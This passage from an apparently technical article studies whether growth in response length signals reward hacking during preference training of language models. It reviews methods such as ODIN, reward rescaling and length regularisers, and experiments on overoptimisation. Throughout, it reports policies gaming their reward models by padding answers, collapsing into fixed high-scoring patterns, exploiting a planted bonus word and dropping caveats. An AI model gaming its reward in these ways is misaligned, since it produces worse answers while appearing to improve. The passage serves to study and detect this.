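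A length coefficient estimated on chat prompts may be wrong for a policy being trained on another kind of task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores for models that search the web, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat and Arena wanted to study them first.

Arena has extended the same regression to biases unrelated to style. Since May 2026 it has counted votes from ordinary chat sessions in which the site inserts a comparison between two models. Voters in those sessions favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model they had just been talking to, so Arena added a term for each bias.

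Style still carries a good deal of information about which model wins. Liu (2026) used style features alone to predict the winners of about 98,000 Arena comparisons and reached an AUC of 0.656. This means that, given one comparison that the first model won and one that it lost, the style features identified the win about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this predictive power must reflect good content that happens to come in a recognisable form.

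Arena has moved further from votes in ranking agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The agent leaderboard it launched in June 2026 uses signals from users' behaviour, such as whether they download the files, express disapproval or have to try again. An index added in October tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished. Longer responses should do little to raise a model's score on measures like these, but the measures have other flaws. Until September, the score for how well a model responds to correction counted only what happened after a user had corrected it, so a model had more chances to do well if it made more mistakes and earned nothing for getting things right the first time.

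The rules for entering models also became stricter after the Llama 4 dispute. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that wants an early public score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Companies may still test several anonymous variants in private before they choose one. A company that picks the variant with the most votes selects for whatever voters like, including any style that the regression doesn't measure.

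### Reading the two curves during training

A training team can calculate both win rates at every checkpoint, preferably with its own SFT model as the baseline. Both curves then start at 50%, and the difference in length from the baseline measures growth since preference training began. With 805 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so a gap of one or two points between the curves is weak evidence of a real difference.

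The team should also avoid refitting the whole correction at each checkpoint. In the invented example, a raw win rate of 59% became a controlled one of 40% when φ was 1.0. If a later fit gave a φ of 1.3, with the raw win rate and the lengths unchanged, the controlled win rate would drop to 35%. The scale s also changes as lengths spread out, so the same number of extra tokens can count for less at a later checkpoint. Estimating a single φ and s from all the checkpoints together, with a separate model term for each checkpoint, removes this source of false movement in the controlled win rate. Alternatively, the team could plot win rate against average length for many checkpoints, much as ODIN plotted scores against length to compare training methods.

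Suppose the raw win rate climbs from 50% to 60% while the length-controlled win rate stays at 50%. The new wins came with longer answers, and the team has no evidence of improvement apart from length. This doesn't show that quality has fallen or that the extra words are padding, because the worked steps in the earlier example would produce the same result. The quickest way to check for padding is to have an editor remove whatever adds nothing from some of the long winning answers, then ask people to choose between the trimmed and original versions. If the editor cuts a lot and people don't prefer the originals, the policy was padding. If the editor finds little to cut, or people prefer the originals, the extra length was at least partly useful.

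It is more worrying if the length-controlled win rate falls while the raw win rate rises. The regression then predicts that the current policy would lose to its starting point at equal length, which is what overoptimisation would look like if the judge favours long answers. Over-correcting for length can also produce this pattern, so human ratings are needed before anyone abandons the run, but it would be a mistake to keep training in the meantime just because the raw win rate is rising.

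When the raw and length-controlled win rates rise together, length probably doesn't explain the gain, unless all the answers have become so long that the length correction no longer works. The gain could still come from formatting, confidence or flattery. If answers are getting shorter and the controlled win rate rises well above the raw one, the team should read the shortest answers first, because length control can make a policy that stops attempting hard questions look better than it is.

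## What happens when length growth is prevented?

Researchers can test what length growth means by training the same model again with the growth blocked. This should produce better answers if the extra length is itself the exploit, but if the length is only a symptom of a reward that the policy can exploit in many ways, blocking it removes the warning and leaves the fault in place. Singhal and colleagues couldn't settle the question because most of their attempts either failed to hold length down or made the reward model worse. Later methods block the growth with fewer of these problems.

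### A reward model that sets length aside

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) changes the reward model instead of penalising the policy. The reward model has two small output layers on top of one language model. One layer gives a quality score q and the other gives a length score ℓ, but only q is used to train the policy.

Three losses shape these scores. A ranking loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the sum q + ℓ, so the two scores together have to predict the raters' choices. A length loss tries to move everything about length into ℓ:

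length loss = |corr(q, tokens)| − corr(ℓ, tokens)

It reaches its minimum of −1 when q is uncorrelated with the number of tokens and ℓ is perfectly correlated with it. The last loss penalises overlap between the two layers' weights, so that the layers pick up different features of the answer. The researchers also fix the size of the weights, since training could otherwise satisfy the last two losses by shrinking q to nothing.

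They trained this model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, an open collection of human-rated conversations. The rank correlation between score and length was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for q, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The accuracy on different kinds of pair suggests that q removed less of the length bias than that result implies. When raters had preferred the shorter answer, q scored it higher 45.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. When they had preferred the longer answer, q scored it higher 82.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the ordinary model. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that q still scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model.

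The score q could keep much of its preference for length among answers to the same prompt, even with no correlation with length across a batch. The length loss computes its correlations over the whole batch, separately for preferred and rejected answers, so it mostly compares answers to different prompts. Policy training, however, depends on differences between answers to the same prompt.

Other tests of ODIN's design gave conflicting results on how much length bias it removes. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* tested it with a 7-billion-parameter model and dialogue data. Accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer rose only from 58.7% to 60.0%. The improvement on such pairs was much larger in Bu and colleagues' WebGPT test.

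### Comparing policies at the same length

Chen and colleagues then trained policies from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model whose answers averaged 220 tokens. They used PPO and ReMax, a simpler method that replaces PPO's value network with the reward for the answer the policy produces by always choosing its likeliest next token. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Vicuna's on 300 prompts, and the researchers calculated

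win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / prompts

A policy that wins 40% of comparisons and loses 30% therefore scores 60. The researchers trained many policies with different settings, plotted win score against average length, and compared the best score each method reached at each length. A single score for each method would have been misleading because GPT-4 favours longer answers.

At response lengths of 210 tokens and above, ODIN's best scores were higher than the ordinary reward model's under both PPO and ReMax, even though the search for the ordinary model was larger and included runs with length penalties and runs with a cap on the reward. Eight students compared answers from policies matched for length at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens. They preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths, by a wider margin at greater lengths.

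This is good evidence that pursuing length had somewhat reduced the quality of the ordinary policies' answers. With less reward available for extra words, training improved the answers in ways it otherwise had not. Some of ODIN's best policies still averaged 260 tokens, so it did not stop growth altogether. The researchers evaluated only three checkpoints per run: step 500, the last step (702), and the one with the highest reward. Their results show better answers at a given length, but not whether quality would have peaked and fallen with further training.

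Simpler ways of limiting length worked less well. A larger KL penalty limited the growth but also kept the win score close to the SFT model's. A length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount of reward per token, improved the scores at a given length, but by less than ODIN did. It also left some padding in the responses. In one published example, the prompt asked for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The policy trained with the length penalty took 69 tokens, corrected the sum twice and offered further help, while ODIN's policy corrected it in 18 tokens.

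### Rescaling the reward

Group Relative Reward Rescaling, the method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

new reward = R / (1 + α · length / average length)

The average covers the answers GRPO has just sampled for the same prompt, so a question that needs long answers gets a larger allowance. R lies between 0 and 1, and in the chat experiments it is the Bradley-Terry probability that the answer beats a reference answer.

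The researchers chose multiplication because a subtracted length penalty lets a policy earn reward by being brief, however bad the answer is. Suppose α is 0.33, a decent answer has R = 0.5 and is 1.5 times the average length, and a nearly empty answer has R = 0.1. Subtracting 0.33 times the relative length leaves the decent answer with 0.005 and the nearly empty one with about 0.1, so training favours the nearly empty one. With rescaling, the decent answer gets about 0.33 and the nearly empty one still gets about 0.1.

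When the researchers subtracted length penalties of several strengths from the reward, answers quickly became shorter and task reward fell every time. Length penalties helped in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so this collapse isn't inevitable, but it is a risk when the penalty is too strong.

The researchers set α in a short calibration phase, choosing the largest value at which an answer with the group's top reward and average length still scores at least as well as the group's average. For chat this gave an α of only 0.00133, so an answer twice the average length loses just 0.13% more of its reward than an average-length one. Surprisingly, such a small penalty can be enough to prevent answers from doubling in length, probably because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group. Once most answers easily beat the reference, their rewards are all close to 1. For example, leads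 of six and seven points over the reference give rewards of 0.9975 and 0.9991. At that stage, doubling the length can lower the reward by nearly as much as an extra point of raw reward raises it.

This would also fit the length curve, which rose and then fell. The table gives results for two sizes of Qwen3, with average answer lengths in brackets. The judge's scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts, are not corrected for length. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

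| Model and benchmark | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 (1,139 tokens) | 85.8 (2,374 tokens) | 85.9 (1,377 tokens) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737 tokens) | 33.9 (1,993 tokens) | 44.1 (859 tokens) |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 (1,171 tokens) | 90.6 (2,343 tokens) | 92.8 (1,178 tokens) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778 tokens) | 53.5 (1,670 tokens) | 55.8 (765 tokens) |

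On Arena-Hard-Auto, the larger model gained 15.6 points with the rescaled reward and 13.4 with ordinary GRPO. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on preventing length growth, and the extra tokens don't seem to have done much harm.

The smaller model's results more strongly support the idea that length was the exploit. Its length-controlled win rate fell by 6.2 points under ordinary GRPO and rose by 4.0 points when the reward accounted for length. These results should be read with some caution because GRPO made the model's AlpacaEval answers 2.7 times as long, and the length correction is less reliable when one model's answers are that much longer.

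The two models also show that a length curve alone provides little information. Under ordinary GRPO, both models' answers on Arena-Hard-Auto roughly doubled in length, but the length-controlled win rate fell for one and rose for the other.

The policies trained with rescaled rewards reached about the same reward-model score as those trained with ordinary GRPO, so extra length wasn't necessary for that score. The benchmark results suggest that better content accounted for much of it, but language models judged both benchmarks and may share some of the reward model's preferences.

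### Overoptimisation without the extra length

Rafailov and colleagues kept measuring quality after it peaked, and their results are the best evidence that reward hacking can persist when length growth is prevented. They trained open language models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries. GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained models' summaries of 256 held-out posts against human-written ones.

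The study compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC. Each works with the implicit reward of the preferred summary minus that of the rejected one. Calling this lead m, the losses are

DPO: −log[1 / (1 + exp(−m))]

IPO: (m − 1)²

SLiC: max(0, 1 − m)

Widening the lead always lowers DPO's loss a little. SLiC's loss stops falling once the lead reaches 1, and IPO's is lowest when the lead is exactly 1. The researchers trained each model with each method at seven strengths of KL constraint, for one pass through the data.

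Win rates showed the usual rise and then fall as KL divergence increased, and most weakly constrained runs peaked within the first quarter of the pass. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimise almost at once. IPO overoptimised less than the other two methods, and showed little or no overoptimisation with the largest model. Win rates followed a similar pattern for a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on a dialogue dataset.

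Rafailov and colleagues then added a length regulariser, proposed by Park and colleagues, to DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The regulariser adjusts the training signal from each pair according to the difference in length between its two answers. It raised length-corrected win rates, but under weak KL constraints the regularised model did worse than ordinary DPO. Win rates still rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the regulariser did not relieve overoptimisation and "might even exacerbate it."

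Their theory offers a reason. Suppose the data contains two summaries of a post, and one rater prefers the first while another prefers the second. DPO's loss is then at its lowest whenever the policy has multiplied both summaries' probabilities by the same factor. The loss is therefore the same whether the policy gives each summary a probability of one half or gives both almost none and puts nearly everything on a third, unrated summary. A length regulariser changes the best ratio between the two rated summaries, but it doesn't constrain the probability of the third.

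In a toy version of this problem, a small network was trained on a single preference between two paths through a decision tree, and DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto paths that weren't in the data. An unrated summary can be bad in many ways without being long, so controlling one feature of the rated summaries offers little protection.

This test covered only one regulariser, one model size and one task, and it relied on GPT-4 to judge the summaries. The models are also small and old. A better length control might have delayed the peak. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* reports more success with a different change to DPO, which gives less weight to the extra tokens in the longer answer of each pair. It raises each extra token's probability to a power between 0 and 1, where 1 gives ordinary DPO and 0 ignores the extra tokens. The resulting models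 wrote answers 10 to 40% shorter than DPO's and did better on chat benchmarks. This is compatible with Rafailov and colleagues' findings, because a method can produce a better final model and still overoptimise if training goes on too long.

### How much of the reward length explains

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how closely the implicit reward followed length during training. They sampled summaries from each checkpoint and fitted a line:

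log(policy's probability / SFT model's probability) = γ · length + error

The left side is DPO's implicit reward without its constant multiplier. The fit's R² is the share of the variation in this reward that length explains.

Length explained more of the reward both in smaller models and under tighter KL constraints. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move from its starting point, relies on the simplest feature that predicts the ratings. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* likewise found that DPO was less sensitive to length in more capable models.

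The two patterns give conflicting evidence about whether length can serve as an alarm. The smallest model relied most on length and overoptimised fastest, as one would expect if length contributed to the problem. But quality fell most clearly under loose KL constraints, where length explained less of the reward. If length were driving the decline, one would expect it to explain more. R² measures only the share of reward variation that length explains, so length's total effect could still have grown in those runs while the effects of other features grew faster. In either case, a declining R² wouldn't mean that the policy had stopped exploiting its reward.

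### Why a single penalty fits badly

To cancel only the length bias, a developer needs to know how the reward model's score changes with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* measured this by training a small network to predict the score from an answer's length alone. On dialogue data, the predicted score rose almost linearly up to 100 tokens, then more slowly and with some fluctuation from 100 to 200. Beyond 200 tokens, the researchers could not distinguish the relation from noise.

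A fixed penalty per token can't correct a length bias at every length if the bias levels off. Suppose the bias adds 1 point over the first 100 tokens, 0.3 points over the next 100 and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.01 points per token cancels the bias for short answers. At 300 tokens, though, the penalty is 3 points and the bias is only 1.3, so a good long answer loses 1.7 points it deserved. A smaller penalty of 0.0043 points per token roughly cancels the bias at 300 tokens but leaves a 100-token answer with an undeserved bonus of about 0.57. The policy would still have a reason to pad short answers, and it would also have a reason to cut long ones.

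The researchers used the fitted curve to train a reward model whose scores correlate as little as possible with the curve's predictions. The new model's accuracy was 71.2% when people preferred the longer answer and 67.4% when they preferred the shorter one, compared with 80.1% and 58.7% for an ordinary reward model. Overall accuracy fell by nearly two points. Using the corrected model instead of the ordinary one to pick the best of eight answers raised the length-controlled win rate from 70.3% to 72.8% and cut the average length from 170 to 146 tokens. ODIN picked even shorter answers, averaging 123 tokens, but its win rate was 71.6%. The differences in win rate are small for a benchmark of 805 prompts, though the ordering was the same with a smaller model.

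The thresholds of 100 and 200 tokens surely don't apply everywhere. Qwen3-8B's answers already averaged more than 1,100 tokens before GRPO doubled them, which would be hard to explain if no reward model favoured length beyond 200. The fitted curve also mixes answers to different prompts, so part of its shape may reflect which questions get long answers. A developer would have to measure the curve for their own reward model and prompts, and again as the answers change.

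### What a penalty does to the warning

Once training penalises length, the length curve mainly shows how strong the penalty is. The covariance formula makes this clear. If training subtracts c points of reward per token, average length at first changes by about

[Cov(length, R) − c · Var(length)] / λ

where the covariance and variance are those among answers to the same prompt. The growth stops when c equals Cov(length, R) / Var(length). If rewards have a standard deviation of one point, lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and the two have a correlation of 0.5, this break-even penalty is 0.01 points per token. With that penalty in place, length stays flat whether or not the policy is exploiting something else.

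Developers can still monitor the break-even penalty if they record the reward model's score before subtracting anything. Chen and colleagues point out that the covariance between reward and length keeps changing during training because the policy's answers change. If the break-even value rises from 0.01 to 0.02, each extra token now raises the reward model's score by twice as much, even though length may have barely changed. Like length, this value can rise because of useful detail as well as padding. A more direct check is to copy a checkpoint and train the copy for a few dozen steps without the penalty. If its answers lengthen quickly, training still favors longer answers.

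ODIN affects the signal less, because it removes some of the reward for length without penalising length. If answers still grow under ODIN, the quality score may still favour length, longer answers may really be earning more reward, or the training algorithm may be adding length independently of the reward. The length curve is therefore still somewhat informative, though the threshold for concern would have to change.

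A penalty can also encourage other exploits. For any other feature g of an answer, the covariance with the penalised reward is

Cov(g, R) − c · Cov(g, length)

A length penalty increases the pressure towards features that are more common in short answers. Confident statements without caveats are one example, and Lamparth and colleagues found that confidence rose and factual accuracy fell as they increased their length penalty. A team that penalises length should therefore look for missing caveats, skipped steps and vague claims, as well as features, such as lists, that the penalty doesn't directly address.

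The usual training statistics are poor substitutes for length growth as a warning. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was usefully related to win rate. IPO appeared to be an exception only because larger models did better on both measures. The probability of the preferred summaries fell as training went on, while quality first rose and then declined. Like KL, that probability shows how far the policy has moved but not when it has moved too far.

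This leaves outside evaluation, which is somewhat easier when length is controlled. If the policy's answers stay close to the SFT model's in length, a judge's preference for longer text can't inflate the win rate much, so a fall in the raw win rate is easier to trust. The evaluations would have to start early. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, one pass through the data took about 720 training steps, so a run that peaked within the first quarter did so by about step 180. Evaluating every 30 steps would give at most six readings by then.

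## Does length growth come before quality falls?

To test whether length growth can serve as an early warning, researchers have to record length and reference quality at the same checkpoints, in runs where quality falls and in runs where it doesn't. Few published experiments do this. The average length in an ordinary training log can also mislead a developer on its own.

### What to log at each checkpoint

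Average response length can rise because the prompts have changed, even if the policy hasn't. Suppose 80% of prompts get answers of about 100 tokens and 20% get answers of about 500, for an average of 180. If the split is 60% to 40% in a later part of the training data, the average rises to 260, a 44% increase. Small batches add noise even when the mix stays the same. If typical answer length varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 200 tokens, and each step uses 32 prompts, the choice of prompts alone would typically shift the average by about 35 tokens.

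Developers can avoid both problems by setting aside a few hundred prompts before training and having the policy answer them at every checkpoint, with the same system prompt and sampling settings. They should also record the spread of lengths. An average rise of 50 tokens could mean that every answer grew by 50 tokens, or that 5% of answers grew by 1,000 while the rest stayed the same. Uniform growth looks like a change of style, whereas a few very long answers suggest that the policy sometimes gets stuck repeating itself. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are enough to tell these cases apart.

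The log should also include the share of answers cut off by the token cap, which *CodeReasoner* (2025), a study of models that reason about code, calls the clipping ratio. Average length becomes almost useless once many answers reach the cap. This happened in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on scores from a language model that checked answers against written criteria, and capped answers at 5,000 tokens. On PRBench, a set of legal and finance tasks, average length grew to about 4,900 tokens, from about 1,900 on legal tasks and 2,400 on finance tasks. At the end of training, the share of answers cut off ranged from 35% to 96%. In one finance run, it had started at 9%.

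Changing the cap also produces false readings. If a developer raises it halfway through a run, answers that used to stop at the old limit continue, and the length curve jumps although the policy is the same. Using one cap for all the monitoring prompts, well above the training cap, is safer. The median length is also fairly robust, since the cap doesn't affect it until half of the answers reach the limit.

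An answer cut off by the length cap is usually worse, so if quality falls after length rises, the cause may be the cap rather than padding. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tested several ways to make a reasoning model write more. As answers grew, fewer reached an end, and performance suffered under all but one method. The paper recommends the share of completed answers as a critical indicator of quality during training.

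Average length shows how far the policy has already moved, while the within-prompt correlation between reward and length shows whether the reward still favours the longer answers among those the policy writes now. A developer can measure this correlation on the SFT model, before length has changed. The measurement takes a fair number of prompts, because with eight answers per prompt, as Singhal and colleagues used, the correlation for a single prompt will typically be 0.38 away from zero even if length and reward are unrelated. Averaging over 200 prompts reduces this error to about 0.03.

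The token cap also distorts the correlation. If all eight answers to a prompt stop at the cap, they have the same length and the correlation is undefined, so the average covers only prompts with at least one answer below the cap. The reward model may also give unfinished answers low scores, which lowers the correlation even though the model still gives higher scores to longer answers when they are complete.

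The last measure to log is the share of the reward gain since the start that is not due to length, calculated by comparing answers of similar length from the SFT model and the current policy. It can distinguish two runs with identical length curves if reward has risen at every length in one run and only through longer answers in the other. It is least reliable early on, when the warning would be most useful. With 500 answers from each model and a reward standard deviation of one point, the total gain has a standard error of about 0.06, so dividing by a total gain of only 0.1 can give almost any ratio. The share becomes more stable as the gain grows, until the two models' answers stop overlapping in length. If the team replaces the reward model during the run, it has to rescore the stored SFT answers with the new one.

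### The collapse of a PPO run in 2023

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, looked for training measurements that would reveal a failing run without human evaluation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with PPO and a reward model trained on professional annotators' choices. From the start, the reward model gave higher scores to notably longer answers in the Chinese test pairs where it disagreed most with the annotators, and those answers tended to contain invented facts.

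Under ordinary PPO, the training loss settled and the reward rose, much as they would in a good run. But people and GPT-4 did not find that higher reward meant better answers, and the policy collapsed into a few fixed patterns that earned unusually high scores. Answer length, KL divergence and perplexity all changed markedly when the reward and the human verdicts diverged. The collapsed policy wrote uniformly longer answers and had lower perplexity on them, meaning it had become more certain of what to write next.

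This is good evidence that length contains information that reward and loss do not, but weaker evidence that it gives an early warning. Zheng and colleagues describe length as changing when human verdicts and reward diverged, and they don't claim that it changed first. They found that they could use these measurements to spot serious deviations promptly, but that it was hard to tell which of two models with similar abilities was better. Detecting collapse could still keep a ruined run from wasting more computing time, though it would not help a developer stop at the best checkpoint.

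Zheng and colleagues compared many ways of restraining PPO, such as clipping the rewards, penalising KL divergence and adding a term that controls how random the policy's output is. Only the last two kept training stable for long. The most important finding for a length alarm, reported in a caption, is that all the methods, including the stable ones, showed the same change in length and perplexity early in training. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this change may reflect a bias in the reward model.

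Zheng and colleagues' collapsed run suggests that length growth is a sign of trouble, but their comparison of runs is equally strong evidence against using it as an early warning. Length grew early in every run, so a developer could not have used early growth to tell which runs were going to collapse. The curves separated later in training, when the measurements corrected themselves with a KL penalty but kept rising under one of the temporarily stable clipping settings. Zheng and colleagues infer that the run with rising measurements would also have collapsed if they had continued it. If they are right, growth that never levels off could be a better signal than growth alone, but a developer has to wait to find out whether it levels off.

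They acknowledge that a stable run isn't necessarily a good one, and they don't report human ratings for each method in the comparison. They did have people rate the models from their final recipe, which combined the most effective methods and stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English helpfulness prompts, people preferred the PPO model's answers 44% of the time and the SFT model's 30% of the time. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 62% and 5%. PPO with suitable constraints could therefore improve answers in this setting, and abandoning every run whose early answers changed in length would have been a mistake.

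### Growth after the best checkpoint

The DPO runs by Park and colleagues come closer to an adequate test of timing. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model for two passes through a dialogue dataset and measured length, KL divergence and win rate at intermediate checkpoints, using the same prompts each time. For the win rate, GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the ones raters had preferred in the dataset.

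In the ordinary run, response length doubled and the win rate peaked within the first tenth of the first pass, or the first 5% of the whole run. Length growth could therefore have preceded the best checkpoint by at most a tenth of a pass, and the rest of the growth came afterwards.

Even if length rises visibly before quality falls, the reason might only be that length is measured more precisely. Preferred answers in the dialogue data had a standard deviation of 74 tokens, so the average length of 256 answers with a similar spread has a standard error of less than 5 tokens. A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A 15-token rise would be obvious, while a 3-point fall in win rate would be indistinguishable from noise. If both changes began at the same step, the length curve would still appear to move first. A developer could use this earlier signal,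 but it wouldn't show that length growth causes or predicts the fall in quality.

Length growth after the best checkpoint could have helped a developer decide when to stop training. By the middle of the first pass, length and KL were climbing with no gain in win rate, so stopping would have been reasonable. The developer would have needed to track win rate as well as length to see this. Stopping would have saved computing time more than it protected quality, since Park and colleagues report a plateau rather than a decline.

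A comparison run added a length regulariser to the same training. Its answers hardly grew, and its win rate improved steadily over both passes. The final model had a higher win rate than the model trained without the regulariser, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Length therefore grew much more in the run that stalled than in the one that kept improving, as a useful warning sign would require.

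However, the researchers had forced the healthy run to stay short, so this comparison doesn't show how often unrestrained runs grow just as much and turn out well. A developer who sees length rising in an ordinary run needs to know that. Park and colleagues' other experiments are also evidence against a fixed limit on length. Some regularised policies with a weak KL constraint matched the average length of ordinary policies with a strong one, yet their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries.

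### Runs from 2025 and 2026

Recent chat experiments often report length only before and after training. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) used GRPO to train two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of which reasons before it answers. Answers grew by 170 words in the reasoning version and by 166 in the other. The paper lists length among the naturally occurring signs of reward hacking, but its before-and-after figures can't show whether length changed before quality did.

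The researchers also ran a test in which any answer containing the word "absolutely" earned a bonus. The version that reasons before answering learned to exploit this sooner, although both versions came to use the word in almost every answer. Their answers had lengthened by almost the same amount in ordinary training, so length growth did not indicate which version would exploit a new flaw faster.

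The Qwen3 runs in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* are a more direct problem for a length alarm, because answers about doubled in length under ordinary GRPO in both models, but the length-controlled win rate fell in only one. An alarm that reacted to early growth would also have been false in the run with rescaled rewards, where answers grew while the policy was making its main gains in chat quality and shrank once performance had stabilised.

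In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent case of quality falling under a preference reward model. They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling replies and short stories. The reward model's score rose throughout, but the policy's benchmark scores peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, and from 58.9 to 54.8 on a creative-writing benchmark.

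Any run can be expected to fall somewhat from its best checkpoint, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. Two runs by Baldo and colleagues help to judge how much. In one, another language model checked the training answers every five steps for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and training then penalised them. Over the last 50 steps, this run averaged 0.08 below its best MindEval score, while the run without penalties averaged 0.30 below. For stories, the drops were 1.3 and 2.9. The decline in counselling therefore looks too large to be luck, and it also appeared in scores from two other language-model judges. The evidence for a decline in stories is somewhat weaker.

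The run without penalties also produced longer replies than the comparison run. This fits the view that length growth accompanies exploitation, but Baldo and colleagues don't say when the replies grew longer. The growth could have come before quality peaked, when a warning would have been useful, or during the decline. Quality also rose and then fell when they trained on whole conversations, and again after they retrained the reward model to reject the bad habits. Length curves from these runs and their penalised counterparts would be a small but valuable set of test cases.

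The results of Plesner and colleagues are evidence against using length as an alarm, although their reward came from written criteria rather than a preference model. On PRBench, answers grew towards the length cap with every language model they used as a checker. Some checkers produced worse policies than others, so the growth could not have shown which policies were worse. Plesner and colleagues also say that their observations can't separate useful elaboration from exploitation.

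On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, answers in the failed runs grew too little to set off an alarm. When Qwen3-8B was the checker, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score fell from 0.16 before training to 0.08, while its answers grew little or slowly. The best checkers raised the same policy's score to 0.34. With another checker, the average answer from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy collapsed from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49, and its score fell from 0.08 before training to 0.03. An alarm for large changes in either direction would have caught this second failure but probably not the first.

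Training on maths and code, where the reward comes from checking answers, shows that the meaning of a change in length depends heavily on the task. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a healthy run in which accuracy on a maths competition rose by more than 10% in 90 steps, and length correlated strongly with accuracy throughout. In *CodeReasoner*, answers became shorter and fewer hit the length cap while the average reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that length collapsed almost to zero under ordinary GRPO, but that answers grew uncontrollably under the paper's own method when the length penalty was removed.

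Length growth is probably healthy more often in reasoning models than in chat models, because a reasoning model can use extra tokens to work out an answer. But in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model that trained for long enough began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. Over the same period it used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was exploring fewer approaches. A count of repeated phrases would have distinguished this growth from the useful growth in the Phi-4 run. Developers can easily add such a count to the length log, and it seems likely to help with chat models too.

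### Counting false alarms

Accounts of failed runs make length look better as a warning than it may be, because they leave out how often it rises when nothing is wrong. Suppose a team trains 100 models and quality eventually falls in 30 of them. It sets an alarm for when average length has grown by some fixed percentage, with these invented results:

| | Quality falls | Quality holds up | Total |
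|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm goes off | 28 | 60 | 88 |
| No alarm | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The alarm goes off in 93% of the bad runs but also in 86% of the good ones, so it looks more useful than it is if you study only bad runs. Of the 88 alarms, 28 (32%) are in bad runs. The team already knew that 30% of its runs go bad, so an alarm barely changes what it should believe about a particular run. The absence of an alarm is more informative, but only 12 runs have no alarm, and 2 of those (17%) go bad.

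A stricter threshold might help. If the alarm went off in 20 of the bad runs and 7 of the good ones, 74% of alarms would be right, but the alarm would miss ten failures. The 74% depends on how common failures are. If only 5% of runs went bad, and the alarm still went off in the same share of bad runs and the same share of good ones, about 26% of alarms would be right. A threshold that works well for an experimental recipe could therefore give mostly false alarms once the team has made its training more reliable.

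If the team stops the run at every alarm, 60 false alarms mean losing 60 good models. If each alarm only prompts an extra evaluation, 60 false alarms may be tolerable, but with the original threshold the alarm goes off in 88 out of 100 runs, so the team might as well schedule an extra evaluation for every run.

The table also leaves out timing. An alarm's lead time is the number of training steps from the alarm to the peak in reference quality. If 18 of the 28 correct alarms came after the peak, the team would have had an early warning in only 10 of its 30 bad runs. Lead time can't be judged without the false alarms, because an alarm that went off at the first step of every run would have the longest possible lead time but wouldn't distinguish bad runs from good ones.

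### An experiment that would settle the timing

No published study seems to have measured how far ahead length growth predicts a fall in quality, or how often it gives a false alarm, across many runs of preference training. The closest is *SimHack* (2026), which covers 325 reinforcement-learning runs on LeetCode programming problems and records answers, rewards and detected reward hacking at each step. Its method predicts when hacking will begin under a planned training recipe before the run starts, with a median error of 11.3%. A model's initial tendency to hack was not enough to predict the onset, which also depended on the recipe and on chance. A study of length would therefore have to repeat each recipe with several random seeds, because one collapsed run and one healthy run might differ only by chance.

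Such a study would need to measure reference quality at every checkpoint, which would be expensive with human raters. A separate gold reward model could provide most of the measurements, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, with people checking a sample. The runs should use several preference reward models, including some with little length bias, and several strengths of KL penalty. The main runs should have no length penalty and a generous token cap, since a penalty or a tight cap would change the signal under test. Researchers should continue each run well past the point where they expect quality to peak. Otherwise, they could count a run as healthy only because they stopped it early.

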